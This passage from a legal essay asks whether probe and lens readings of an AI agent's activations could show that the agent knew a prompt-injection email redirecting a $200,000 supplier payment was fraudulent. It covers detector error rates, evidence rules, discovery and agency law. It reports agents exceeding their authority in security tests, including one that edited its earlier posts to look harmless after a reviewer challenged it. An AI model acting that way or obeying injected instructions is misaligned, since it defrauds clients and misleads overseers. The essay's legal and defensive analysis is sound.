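| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

Of these methods, the Jacobian lens comes closest to measuring a suspicion that the agent could report. On Gemma, it was barely better than guessing at telling successful attacks from harmless prompts, although it scored 0.711 across all attacks. An expert who quoted the 0.711 in the bookkeeping case would overstate how well the lens works on successful attacks, which are the kind that lead to lawsuits.

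Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easier for a model to recognise and to reject. A subtler one may leave less trace of suspicion and affect the response more. Since people sue over attacks that succeeded, courts will mostly see cases with weak signs of recognition.

Exposure signals show the opposite pattern. Gupta and Tembey found them stronger in successful attacks on both models. Kale and Vishwanath found something similar in new applications. For four of the six models, attacks their probe caught had succeeded much more often than those it missed. The client's expert should therefore expect a strong exposure signal in almost any case that reaches court, so the signal does not show that the agent knew more than other agents did.

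The comparison has important limits, most of which Gupta and Tembey point out. They tested two fairly small models with one prompt format, and they adapted the methods to a setting the methods weren't designed for. Their lens detector is a classifier trained on summary features of the lens's output, whereas Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude models and read the lens's words directly. The detector also uses the first 20 tokens of the response. A model that openly refuses an attack may write about the attack in those tokens, which could raise the lens's score on failed attacks.

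The role probe measured how much the planted text resembled a system message, while Ye and colleagues had measured how much it resembled the user's words. The exposure probe was trained on AgentDojo's multi-step tasks but was applied here to single prompts.

The successful attacks also differed from the failed ones in wording. To get enough successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that worked, and these make up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma. Many of the attacks asked for things like a hidden system prompt, which is very different from asking to update a supplier's bank details. The 0.519 figure is a good reason to demand error rates for successful attacks, but it does not show that the lens would fail on the bookkeeping firm's agent.

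### What a sound reading would need

An expert could recompute the activations from the day of the payment without a recording of them. A model computes the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, whenever it processes the same tokens with the same weights (the numbers fixed by training). Kale and Vishwanath obtained their activations by running the models again over saved conversations. Few companies would store activations for every invoice, because they take up so much space. In a model with 60 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, they take up about a megabyte per token, or almost 100 gigabytes for a run of 100,000 tokens.

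The expert would need the exact model version, the agent's tool definitions, the firm's instructions to it and every token it read or wrote. That includes the agent's full reasoning, because the model may process it at later steps and a summary would produce different activations. Gupta and Tembey recorded the exact revision of each model and a digital fingerprint of each input, so another researcher can check that a rerun used the same model and inputs.

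With those records, the expert could build controls for this run. Kale and Vishwanath inserted injections into clean runs on four models, and in 85–89% of cases got exactly the prompt from the attacked run. An expert could do the reverse, replacing the stranger's email in the bookkeeping run with a real supplier's notice of new bank details. If the probe or lens gives similar results for the real notice, the original reading is weak evidence of suspicion. The expert would also need error rates for the same model in similar work, measured on attacks that succeeded.

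Another risk is that experts will choose whichever reading helps their side. A model has dozens of layers, a run has thousands of positions, and Gupta and Tembey's five methods ranked attacks differently, so an expert who tried them all could probably find a reading that supported either side. Gupta and Tembey guarded against this by fixing every score before matching it with the attack's outcome. Experts in a lawsuit already know the outcome, but they could agree on the method, layer and position before taking any readings.

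A claim that a suspicion affected the payment would also need a causal test. Because an agent's output is partly random, the expert would have to rerun the agent many times with the suspicion intact and many times with it altered. The opposing expert should be able to run these tests too, along with any that the first expert did not think of.

### Rule 702 and *Daubert*

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an expert to persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. A 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not". In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee that drafts the rules, explains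 that many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury, as questions of how much weight to give the testimony.

The Supreme Court set out how judges should assess the reliability of scientific testimony in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a drug caused birth defects. Judges can consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use and whether scientists in the field accept it. The list is flexible, and the Court later extended the approach to technical experts of all kinds.

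Exposure probes do fairly well on testing and publication. Their error rates are a bigger problem because they depend heavily on the model, the application and the examples chosen for comparison. There are also no agreed standards for choosing a layer or a threshold. An opposing lawyer could draw heavily on Kale and Vishwanath's criticism of the usual evaluation to challenge the probe evidence.

*Daubert* also requires that expert testimony fit the question in dispute. The Court's example was the phases of the moon, which can help show whether a night was dark but not whether someone was likely to behave irrationally that night. Similarly, an exposure probe could pass every reliability test for detecting injected text and still not fit the question of what the agent knew. A judge could allow an expert to testify that the probe detected exposure but exclude the further claim that the agent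 knew the email was fraudulent. The testimony allowed would then add little to the evidence of the email itself.

Evidence from the Jacobian lens fits better, since it concerns something closer to suspicion, but its reliability is harder to establish. It could also be prejudicial. Under Rule 403, a judge can exclude evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. A slide showing "fraud" and "poison" among the words linked to an agent's activations could sway a jury far more than the method's error rate justifies, especially if the jury hasn't seen the words that appear when the agent reads a genuine invoice.

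Many disputes like the bookkeeping case would go to state courts, which have their own rules of evidence. Some of these courts, including New York's, still ask mainly whether scientists generally accept a method. It would be hard to show general acceptance for any method of reading an agent's suspicions while researchers still disagree over what the methods measure.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert takes the stand and relies on a probe. Whether it applies is less clear when the firm's IT manager simply prints a line from a monitoring system reading "injection score 0.97". The manager can confirm where the printout came from without knowing whether the score means anything. Existing rules make it fairly easy to authenticate a computer record, but authentication does not show that the score is reliable.

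Furman's committee drafted Rule 707 to close that gap. The version it published for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's requirements to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same evidence would have had to meet them coming from a witness. Baker Botts counted more than 70 written comments. In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward and redrafted it for further study. The new draft covers only products of artificial intelligence and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

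The redraft would need another round of public comment. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

The draft's explanatory note is still useful because a judge can already ask much the same questions under Rule 702. These include whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, what records it keeps or deletes, whether someone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. The note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, courts should usually find that its proponent hasn't shown the method to be reliable, though validation studies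 can still show that it is. Kale and Vishwanath's results are a reason for caution about that exception, because a probe can reach an AUROC of 0.99 in a validation study and still flag most clean conversations.

### Who holds the weights and the logs

The evidence in the bookkeeping case is split between companies. If the firm rents a closed model, only the developer has the weights, and it may also hold the full reasoning and the results of any injection monitor it runs. The firm has the mailbox, the supplier records, its instructions to the agent and the payment history, while the client has almost nothing. With an open-weight model, either expert can download the weights and repeat the analysis, as long as the firm kept the inputs and knows which version it used.

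The law firm Lowenstein discussed similar problems in an August 2026 alert about three incidents in which AI agents acted outside their authority during security tests. One involved Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute had only the model provider's summaries of the agent's reasoning, and it cautioned that these might be less faithful than the original. Anthropic, investigating its own models, had the full reasoning traces. A small bookkeeping firm is unlikely to get more than summaries without a court order, since even a government evaluator did not.

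Agents can also alter the evidence. After a human reviewer challenged the agent in the institute's case, it edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless. A bookkeeping agent that can delete mail could remove the stranger's message, either on the attacker's instructions or while tidying the inbox. Lowenstein advises companies to consider whether an agent needs to change records that may become evidence, and to keep a separate log that the agent cannot edit. It also suggests testing whether the records alone would reveal the agent's instructions, model version, credentials and approvals, and which of those records would still exist after 90 days. When Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 old test runs, the earliest was about three months old.

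### What discovery can compel

In a federal civil case, each side can demand relevant material from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party copy, test or sample documents and electronic data in another party's possession, custody or control. If the client sues only the firm, the client can seek the developer's records by subpoena, though courts protect outsiders more than parties from expense and from having to reveal trade secrets.

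Courts have ordered AI companies to hand over large amounts of data. In the copyright litigation brought by *The New York Times* and others, OpenAI had to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and later to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. But the party requesting data often depends on the developer to say what exists. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta, in one case, listed only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, as training material. The judge doubted that the list was complete, but the plaintiffs had no easy way to check it.

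Internal evidence can also be hard to obtain, because activations usually do not exist until someone runs the model again. Parties generally must produce what they already have, but need not create new documents for their opponents. A party seeking activations would do better to ask to test the model under Rule 34. Some precedent treats short-lived data as discoverable. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered a website to start saving and producing server data that it had held only briefly in working memory. But that order concerned future data, and ordinary server logs are far smaller than a model's activations.

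A company must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant data once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. If it does not, and the lost data cannot be replaced, Rule 37(e) lets a court order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. To tell the jury to assume that the data was unfavourable, the court must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of it. Losing a file of activations may therefore have no consequences if the weights and the full transcript survive, since an expert can compute the activations again. Losing the transcript or retiring the model version without keeping a copy would do more damage. The client's lawyer should ask both companies to preserve the transcript and the model version as soon as the theft comes to light, before they are routinely deleted.

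Even if the developer has everything, the judge must decide whether the request is proportionate. The relevant factors include the amount at stake, each side's access to the information, the burden of producing it and how much it would help to resolve the case. For a loss of $200,000, a court is unlikely to order a developer to hand over the weights of a leading commercial model. It might order the developer to run agreed tests on its own computers while both experts watch, or let an expert work there under a confidentiality order, as courts often do with secret source code in patent cases. (European product liability rules put more pressure on companies, since a refusal to disclose evidence can lead a court to presume that the product was defective.)

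The developer's best objection may be that the tests wouldn't affect the outcome. If letting an unverified email redirect a payment is enough to make the firm liable, the court can decide the case from the firm's settings and the payment record. To justify an expensive examination of the model, the client would have to show that any suspicion the agent had would legally count as somebody's knowledge or bear on another disputed issue.

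## What the law means by knowledge, and whether an agent can have it

Suppose a human clerk at the bookkeeping firm, instead of an agent, opens the stranger's email. She thinks something is wrong with the request, but changes the supplier's bank details anyway and pays the $200,000. Lawyers have established ways of describing what she knew. Anyone who argues that an agent knew the email was fraudulent has to show that one of those descriptions also fits the agent.

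### Four levels of fault

The Model Penal Code is a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, completed in 1962. Many states have based their criminal codes on it. Section 2.02, as reprinted in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, defines four levels of fault, and a prosecutor has to prove the required level for each element of a crime. One element might be a fact about the situation, such as that the supplier did not send the email. The four levels apply to such a fact as follows.

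| Level | What the Code requires | A clerk at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She is aware of the fact, or believes or hopes that it is so | Shares the proceeds with the stranger and hopes the email is fake |
| Knowledge | She is aware of the fact | Recognises the email as fake and pays |
| Recklessness | She consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from law-abiding conduct | Thinks the email may well be fake, but pays because checking is a nuisance |
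| Negligence | She should be aware of such a risk, and missing it is a gross departure from reasonable care | Notices nothing, though almost any bookkeeper would have |

Proof of a higher level also satisfies a lower one. If the definition of a crime does not specify a level, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. Negligence is the only level that does not require the clerk to have noticed anything.

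Under section 2.02(7) of the Code, a person knows that a fact exists if she is aware of a high probability that it does, unless she actually believes that it doesn't. A clerk who thinks the email is almost certainly fake therefore pays knowingly, but one who sees the same warning signs and persuades herself that the supplier has changed banks does not, however foolish that belief is. States have adopted the rule in slightly different words. New Jersey's version, in Justia's *2022 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2022), includes awareness of a high probability in the definition of "knowingly".

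### Wilful blindness

Federal courts also treat some people as knowing what they took care not to find out. The leading case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). According to the Supreme Court's opinion, a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha bought an SEB deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied it. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied the design. He found none, and Pentalpha began selling the copies to an American company.

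The Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. It rejected the lower court's test of deliberate indifference to a known risk, because a merely reckless person also knows of a risk and because the test required no active effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha still lost, because withholding information from the lawyer was such an effort. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* describes this as the first time the Court had held that wilful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and suggests that the standard could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge.

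The two rules can give different results for the clerk. If she is almost sure the email is fake and pays without phoning the supplier, she acts knowingly under section 2.02(7), which doesn't require her to have avoided learning the truth. Under *Global-Tech*, her lawyer could argue that failing to phone is not a deliberate action. That argument would fail if she had hidden the email from a colleague who always phones to check.

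### Actual and constructive knowledge

In a civil claim, the client may not have to prove what the clerk was thinking. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law by the same institute, distinguishes between what a person knows, has reason to know and should know. The clerk knows the email is fake if she is actually aware of it. She has reason to know if she already has information from which a reasonable person would infer it, such as a misspelt sender's address on her screen. She should know if a reasonable person in her position would have found out while carrying out a duty to someone else. For example, if her duty to the client includes phoning the supplier on the number already on file, she should know what the call would have revealed, even if the email looks perfect.

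Lawyers often use "constructive knowledge" for what a person should have known but didn't. It depends partly on the facts the person had, but it doesn't require the person to have drawn the right conclusion from them. A clerk who reads a misspelt address that points to fraud, and thinks nothing of it, may have constructive knowledge of the fraud but not actual knowledge of it.

### The argument that the agent knew

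If the agent takes the clerk's place, the client's lawyer might argue as follows:

1. To know that an instruction is unauthorised is to be aware of it or to believe it.
2. A representation that guides action as a belief does is a belief.
3. The agent had such a representation when it read the stranger's email.
4. So the agent knew.

The hardest case for this argument is a signal that a probe can read but that never affects anything the agent does.

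Being "aware" of a fact could mean consciously experiencing it, or only being able to use it in thinking, speaking and deciding. Courts have never needed to separate the two in people, who normally have both. If the law requires experience, no recording of activations can establish knowledge, because researchers have no accepted test for experience in a machine. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 article on intent and AI, that the law does not require experience. In their view, courts infer mental states from evidence of conduct and ask whether that evidence justifies treating the conduct as knowing, whatever the defendant experienced.

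Even on that view, registering a fact isn't the same as being aware of it. An eye tracker on the clerk's screen might show her gaze stopping briefly on the misspelt address. Her visual system could have taken in the letters without her noticing anything. We would say that she had reason to know, and perhaps that she was careless, but not that she knew. Like the eye-tracker record, an exposure signal with no further effect shows only that the information was registered.

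A probe reading of 0.97 wouldn't by itself satisfy the high-probability rule, because the number is the probe's estimate and doesn't show that the agent was aware of a high probability. Similarly, if a doctor reads a scan and puts the chance of a tumour at 97%, it doesn't follow that the patient was aware of a high probability of having one.

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that many of the mental states the law refers to are plausibly functional properties, defined by the role they play. On this account, an intention is largely a plan or disposition to act in ways that further some end. The same approach would treat a belief as a state that combines with a person's goals to produce action, supports further inferences and affects what the person says, so a signal that affects nothing would not count as a belief.

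The lawyer can fairly reply that the clerk's suspicion didn't stop her from paying either, so knowledge need not change the act that causes the harm. But the clerk's belief would affect her other behavior. She wouldn't send her own savings to the same account, she might admit her doubts to a friend, and she would probably choose her words carefully if the client called. We can also explain why she paid despite her belief, for example because she was lazy or had taken a bribe.

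Such an explanation is harder to give for the agent. If it believed the email was fraudulent and its goal was to protect the client's money, it should have stopped. Since it paid, it lacked the belief, it lacked the goal, or the belief did not affect its decision. An expert who says the agent had the belief should be able to say what else the belief would have changed, such as the agent's answer to a direct question or its willingness to make the same payment from a different account.

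Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the agent had a representation that guides action. The inert signal is not one, because by definition it doesn't affect what the agent does. If the lawyer counted any representation that an expert can read, the agent would have one, but having one would no longer plausibly amount to belief. The clerk's visual system represented the misspelling, and a ledger represents what a firm owes without believing anything. The argument seems stronger than it is because it can switch between these two senses of "representation". It would be much stronger if removing the suspicion changed what the agent reported.

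Another approach is to ignore activations and judge the agent by its behaviour. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence, then averaging the scores. The test, which they have not yet validated, is designed to help decide how much oversight a system needs. It wouldn't show what the bookkeeping agent believed about one email. Two agents could both score high and make the payment, even if the email deceived one and the other suspected fraud.

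Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the agent knew, and the Model Penal Code applies to persons, which it defines as natural persons and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, illustrate this difficulty with the example of a hospital whose billing agent is told to maximise receipts and obey the law. The agent starts assigning false codes that inflate what the government pays. Health care fraud requires someone to act knowingly and willfully, and no human did. A prosecutor who charged the hospital would need to prove that particular employees had wrongful intent. If a court treated the agent as an employee, its "intent" would still be too opaque to prove.

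Internal evidence could help with the opacity, but it would not make the agent an employee or supply a human who knew. Whether a company can take on its agent's knowledge is a separate question of imputation. (The stranger plainly knew everything, and a prosecutor could treat the agent as the stranger's instrument.)

### Judging people by objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think it is a mistake to search for the machine's state of mind. AI systems, at least current ones, do not have intentions in the way that people do, so if liability required intention, companies could escape it by using AI. They propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and hold the people who design, maintain and use it to objective standards such as reasonable care, so that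 nobody gets a lighter duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent.

Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a chatbot invents a list of crimes and attributes them to someone, they see no point in asking what the chatbot knew. They would treat it as a possibly defective product and examine how its designers trained, tested and filtered it. A human who deliberately prompts a chatbot for defamatory material about a public figure and publishes it would still be liable under the ordinary rules.

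On this view the agent has no knowledge for the client to prove, so the client doesn't need a recording of its activations for that purpose. The recording could still be evidence about the design.

Ayres and Balkin treat people and machines differently because, they argue, subjective standards protect human freedom. The Supreme Court required proof of a culpable mental state for criminal threats in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) partly because people who fear prosecution may censor their own lawful speech. An AI program has no such fear, but the people who deploy it would be the ones paying damages or going to prison, and an objective standard could deter them from doing useful and lawful things. That risk is acceptable in the bookkeeping case, where a professional firm already owes its clients reasonable care. It is more serious in criminal law, because a firm's owner who was merely careless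 could be guilty of a crime that requires knowledge. Peterson and Nolette note that US courts generally require some personal blame before imposing serious criminal penalties. A legislature could create an offence of negligence instead, but it would then be choosing to punish something other than knowledge.

Gervais and Nay share the conclusion that humans should be responsible, but not the view that a machine's lack of a mind settles the question of intent. They regard intent as a tool for deciding who answers for what. In contract law, someone who signs an agreement as a joke may be bound by it if the other side reasonably took it seriously. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. So a court can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose and attribute it to the people behind the system without treating the system as a person. The factors that Gervais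 and Nay would consider are:

- how much initiative the system took without human control;
- whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour;
- how risky the setting was.

Most of these concern behaviour and context, so an internal signal with no effect on behaviour would carry little weight. Internal evidence bears most directly on whether anyone can explain what the system did. Gervais and Nay suggest that when a company controls a system it can't explain, a court might draw inferences against the company or require less proof from the other side. A convincing account of the agent's internal processing could therefore help the bookkeeping firm, even if it reflected badly on the agent.

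The two authors reject the idea of a guilty machine and look for recklessness in the decision to deploy it. They compare this with the law on animals, where an owner's liability for a dog bite can depend on what the owner knew about the dog, and the dog's own knowledge is irrelevant. They add that a company which deliberately declines to test an opaque system may be wilfully blind. That seems to go further than *Global-Tech* allows. A firm that skips testing may know that its agent is generally vulnerable to prompt injection, but that does not mean it believes a particular email is highly likely to be fraudulent. Its decision is better described as reckless or negligent, unless the crime or tort only requires knowledge of the general weakness.

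### Giving the agent duties of its own

O'Keefe and colleagues come closest to treating an agent's internal state as legally significant in itself. They propose that the law impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and that it require companies to design agents that obey those duties. To decide whether an agent has broken a duty that involves a mental state, someone has to work out what the agent knew or intended.

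They offer several methods for determining what an agent knew, without committing to any. A simple rule would treat an agent as knowing any information that someone gave it while it was running, much as courts treat a corporation as having notice of what is in its own records. An agent's reasoning trace could also be evidence, although they warn against inferring innocence from a trace that contains no guilty thoughts. Interpretability research might eventually show whether a model foresaw a consequence of its action. Judges or juries could consider all of this alongside the agent's instructions and past behaviour.

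The simple rule would be of limited help to the client. The bookkeeping agent read the stranger's email, so under the rule it knew what the email said, which was that the supplier had changed banks. The email did not say that the sender was lying, so the agent would have had to infer that. The rule makes internal evidence unnecessary for proving what the agent read, but it does not establish what the agent concluded. For that, O'Keefe and colleagues would need the other methods, with their problems of error rates and causal testing.

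They also have a fallback that doesn't depend on mental states. A law for AI agents could prohibit the harmful act alone, such as making a false statement to obtain property, or the test could be whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. Either version might suit their purpose of getting companies to build agents that don't break the law. But a finding that the agent broke its duty is only a first step toward deciding who repays the $200,000, because the agent has no money.

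### The agent's record as evidence about people

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would use the agent's characteristics as evidence of what humans intended, foresaw and neglected, without blaming the agent itself. The goals that developers built into the system are evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of foresight, and its safeguards are evidence of the care that the developers took.

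Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer can't plead ignorance of a risk recorded in its system's logs, just as a drug company can't call a side effect unforeseeable if its own clinical data predicted it. The evidence they have in mind includes confidence scores and logged warnings, which courts could admit as they do a manufacturer's internal safety reports. It would be evidence of what a reasonable developer with the same tool would have foreseen, and so of constructive knowledge.

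This works well for an alarm that existed at the time. If the developer ran an injection monitor and it flagged the stranger's email before the payment, the developer had the information in its own records, although the high rate of false alarms would affect how seriously a reasonable company should have taken it. The bookkeeping case is different because nobody had interpreted the activations until after the loss, whereas the clinical data in the comparison were already results that the drug company's staff could read.

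A developer might still be at fault for not building the monitor if a reasonable developer would have built one. That claim is about a missing precaution, so the client would have to prove that the monitor was feasible and would have worked. Calling the unread signal "constructive knowledge" would excuse the client from proving this.

Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that a developer who trains a model on data about a risk can't later claim ignorance of it. They admit that courts would have to work out the limits of this idea. Those limits would need to be tight, because developers train large models on much of the public internet, which describes almost every known way of cheating a business. Without some further condition, every such developer would have constructive knowledge of nearly every risk.

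### A programmer's knowledge: *Quoine v B2C2*

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose state of mind counts when software makes a deal on its own. B2C2 used an automated program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault on the exchange cut off its supply of outside market prices. B2C2's program fell back on a price that its programmer had set in advance, and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

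Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 knew it, which could make the contracts void. But no human at B2C2 was involved when the program made the trades. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges upheld the finding that Quoine was liable. They looked to the programmer's knowledge. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test was whether the programmer had actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and had acted to take advantage of that mistake.

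The judges also had to decide at what time the programmer's knowledge mattered. The trial judge, whom SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen* quotes, considered the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the relevant part of the program. The Court of Appeal extended the period up to when the contract was made. Quoine relied on an email that the programmer sent the next morning about a "major" database breakdown, but Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal allows Claims against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) explains that this could show only what he thought after the trades. A probe reading taken after a theft may reveal the agent's state at the right time, but it has a related weakness, because no human had that information until later.

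According to RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*, the majority looked to the programmer's knowledge because he sets an algorithm's parameters and it will generally do only what he has programmed it to do. The judges called B2C2's program deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. A language model can also be deterministic if its operator turns off the randomness in its choice of words. Even then, the court's reasoning would not apply to it, because that reasoning depended on a person having chosen the fallback price in *Quoine*. A court could ask him why he had chosen it and when he expected the program to use it.

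The developer's staff chose the bookkeeping agent's training data and rewards, and the training process then set its billions of parameters. No engineer chose a rule that would make the agent accept the stranger's email. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

A court could adapt the approach by asking what the people who trained and configured the agent knew about how it would handle emails of this kind. The developer's engineers may have known from testing that a certain share of injections succeed. The firm's staff knew that they had let the agent change bank details without anyone checking. The *Quoine* test, though, would require them to know something much stronger, roughly that only a fraudster would send the agent such a request. They did not know that, because real suppliers change banks too. They knew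 only of a risk, which is a matter for recklessness and negligence.

Lord Mance, dissenting in *Quoine*, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious. Under an equivalent test for the bookkeeping firm, a court could decide by reading the email whether an honest bookkeeper who saw it would have realised at once that it was fake.

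## When a company is treated as knowing what its agent registered

A company has no mind of its own, so courts work out what it knew from what the people acting for it knew. If a clerk at the bookkeeping firm had recognised the stranger's email as a fake, a court would ordinarily treat the firm as knowing this too, even if she had told nobody. The client wants the same rule to apply to the AI agent. That would require the law to attribute an AI agent's knowledge to the company it acts for, and the agent to have had some relevant knowledge.

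### Why the law imputes knowledge

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006, sets out the rule of imputation in section 5.03. The law treats a principal, the person or company for whom a legal agent acts, as having notice of any fact that the legal agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the legal agent's duties. The rule has exceptions for legal agents who act against the principal and for those who owe someone else a duty to keep the fact secret.

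In *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, DeMott (2003) explains the rule with the example of an art collector called Isabella. Her representative, Bernard, sells one of her paintings as a Vermeer. He knows it is a forgery, but she does not. The law imputes his knowledge to her, so the buyer can sue her for fraud.

DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, finds the traditional justifications for imputing knowledge incomplete. One treats a principal and a legal agent as a single person, which implies that knowledge should pass in both directions, but courts do not charge a legal agent with what only the principal knows. Another presumes that legal agents fulfill their duty to report important facts, but courts impute knowledge even when the principal can prove that the legal agent kept quiet, or when the principal had told the legal agent to keep quiet.

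DeMott prefers a justification based on control. Isabella chooses Bernard, instructs him and decides how to pay him. Without imputation, she could pay him by commission and hint that she doesn't want to hear about forgeries. She would keep the profit from any that went undetected and could plead ignorance if one was discovered. Imputation removes that advantage and gives companies a reason to supervise people carefully and build good reporting systems, though it applies even to a principal who has done both.

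Much of this reasoning applies to software. The bookkeeping firm chose its agent, wrote its instructions and decided what it had to report. If the firm could avoid imputation by replacing a clerk with a software agent, it would have a reason to do so. But Bernard could easily have told Isabella what he is hiding, while the bookkeeping agent may have been unable to report what the probe detected, in which case better incentives would not have helped.

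### Whether software can be a legal agent

Under a comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a legal agent because it is not a person with legal capacity. Programs are instead instruments of their users, so if one malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the consequences for its user are the same as if any other instrument had malfunctioned. Mukherjee and Chang likewise conclude that AI systems are property under current law, and cite the federal ruling that an AI system cannot be an inventor on a patent.

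On this view, the firm may be liable for the payment because it used the tool that made it, but a tool has no knowledge for the law to impute to the firm. In a similar example from DeMott, Isabella shows a buyer a printed catalogue that wrongly attributes the painting to Vermeer. Whether she has committed fraud depends on what she knew about the painting.

A court or legislature could change the rule. Mukherjee and Chang note that Roman law made masters liable for the business dealings of slaves, who had no legal personhood, and that the extent of this liability depended on what the master had authorised. This is a precedent for holding someone liable for a non-person's transactions, but imputing the non-person's knowledge to them would be a further step.

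It would also raise the question of whose legal agent the model is. Under the Restatement, a legal agent and its principal agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. When the bookkeeping agent pays an invoice, it acts on the firm's behalf and under the firm's instructions. The developer also has some control, since it trained the model and may be able to restrict it, and Anthropic lists itself among its model's "principals". But control alone does not make someone a principal, and the developer has no part in the payment, so the firm is the better candidate.

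If a court decided that the agent acted for both companies, the confidentiality exception would matter. A lawyer's knowledge does not pass to one client if telling that client would breach a duty to another. Similarly, if the developer has promised not to look at the firm's mail, a fact in that mail should not pass to the developer. Without a limit like this, a developer would count as knowing the private business of every company that used its model.

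The firm would face a similar problem with what the model learned in training. According to DeMott, most American courts impute material facts however the legal agent learned them, while English courts have paid more attention to the circumstances. In an 1884 English case, a company's secretary learned of a claim on its shares at a family gathering, and the court declined to impute his knowledge to the company. Courts developed the American rule for people, who know far less than a model, and under it a deployer might be charged with knowing any relevant fact that its model had picked up in training and could still recall.

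### A hijacked agent and a disloyal employee

If a court nevertheless treats the AI agent as the firm's legal agent, the firm will probably invoke the adverse-interest exception, which protects a principal whose legal agent has turned against it. In another of DeMott's examples, Bernard buys land for Isabella and learns that someone else has an unrecorded claim on it. If he says nothing because he wants his commission, the law imputes his knowledge to her, since his silence is a predictable result of how she pays him. If he says nothing because the seller bribed him, the law does not impute his knowledge to her, because the inducement came from outside.

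A planted instruction comes from outside, as a bribe does, but a bribe gives Bernard a private interest in betraying Isabella. The bookkeeping agent gains nothing from the theft and may have been doing what it took to be its job. The firm also let the stranger reach the agent by connecting the agent to an open mailbox and telling it to act on suppliers' emails. DeMott ties the exception to conduct that the principal's own controls and incentives cannot explain. Here, the firm's arrangements explain much of what happened, so the agent is more like a deceived employee than a bribed one.

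That creates a problem for the client, because strong internal evidence that the agent knew about the fraud could also help the firm. A deceived employee isn't disloyal, so the exception doesn't apply, but she doesn't know about the fraud either, so there is no guilty knowledge to impute. If the client proves that the agent recognised the fraud and obeyed the stranger anyway, the agent looks more disloyal and the firm has a better argument for the exception.

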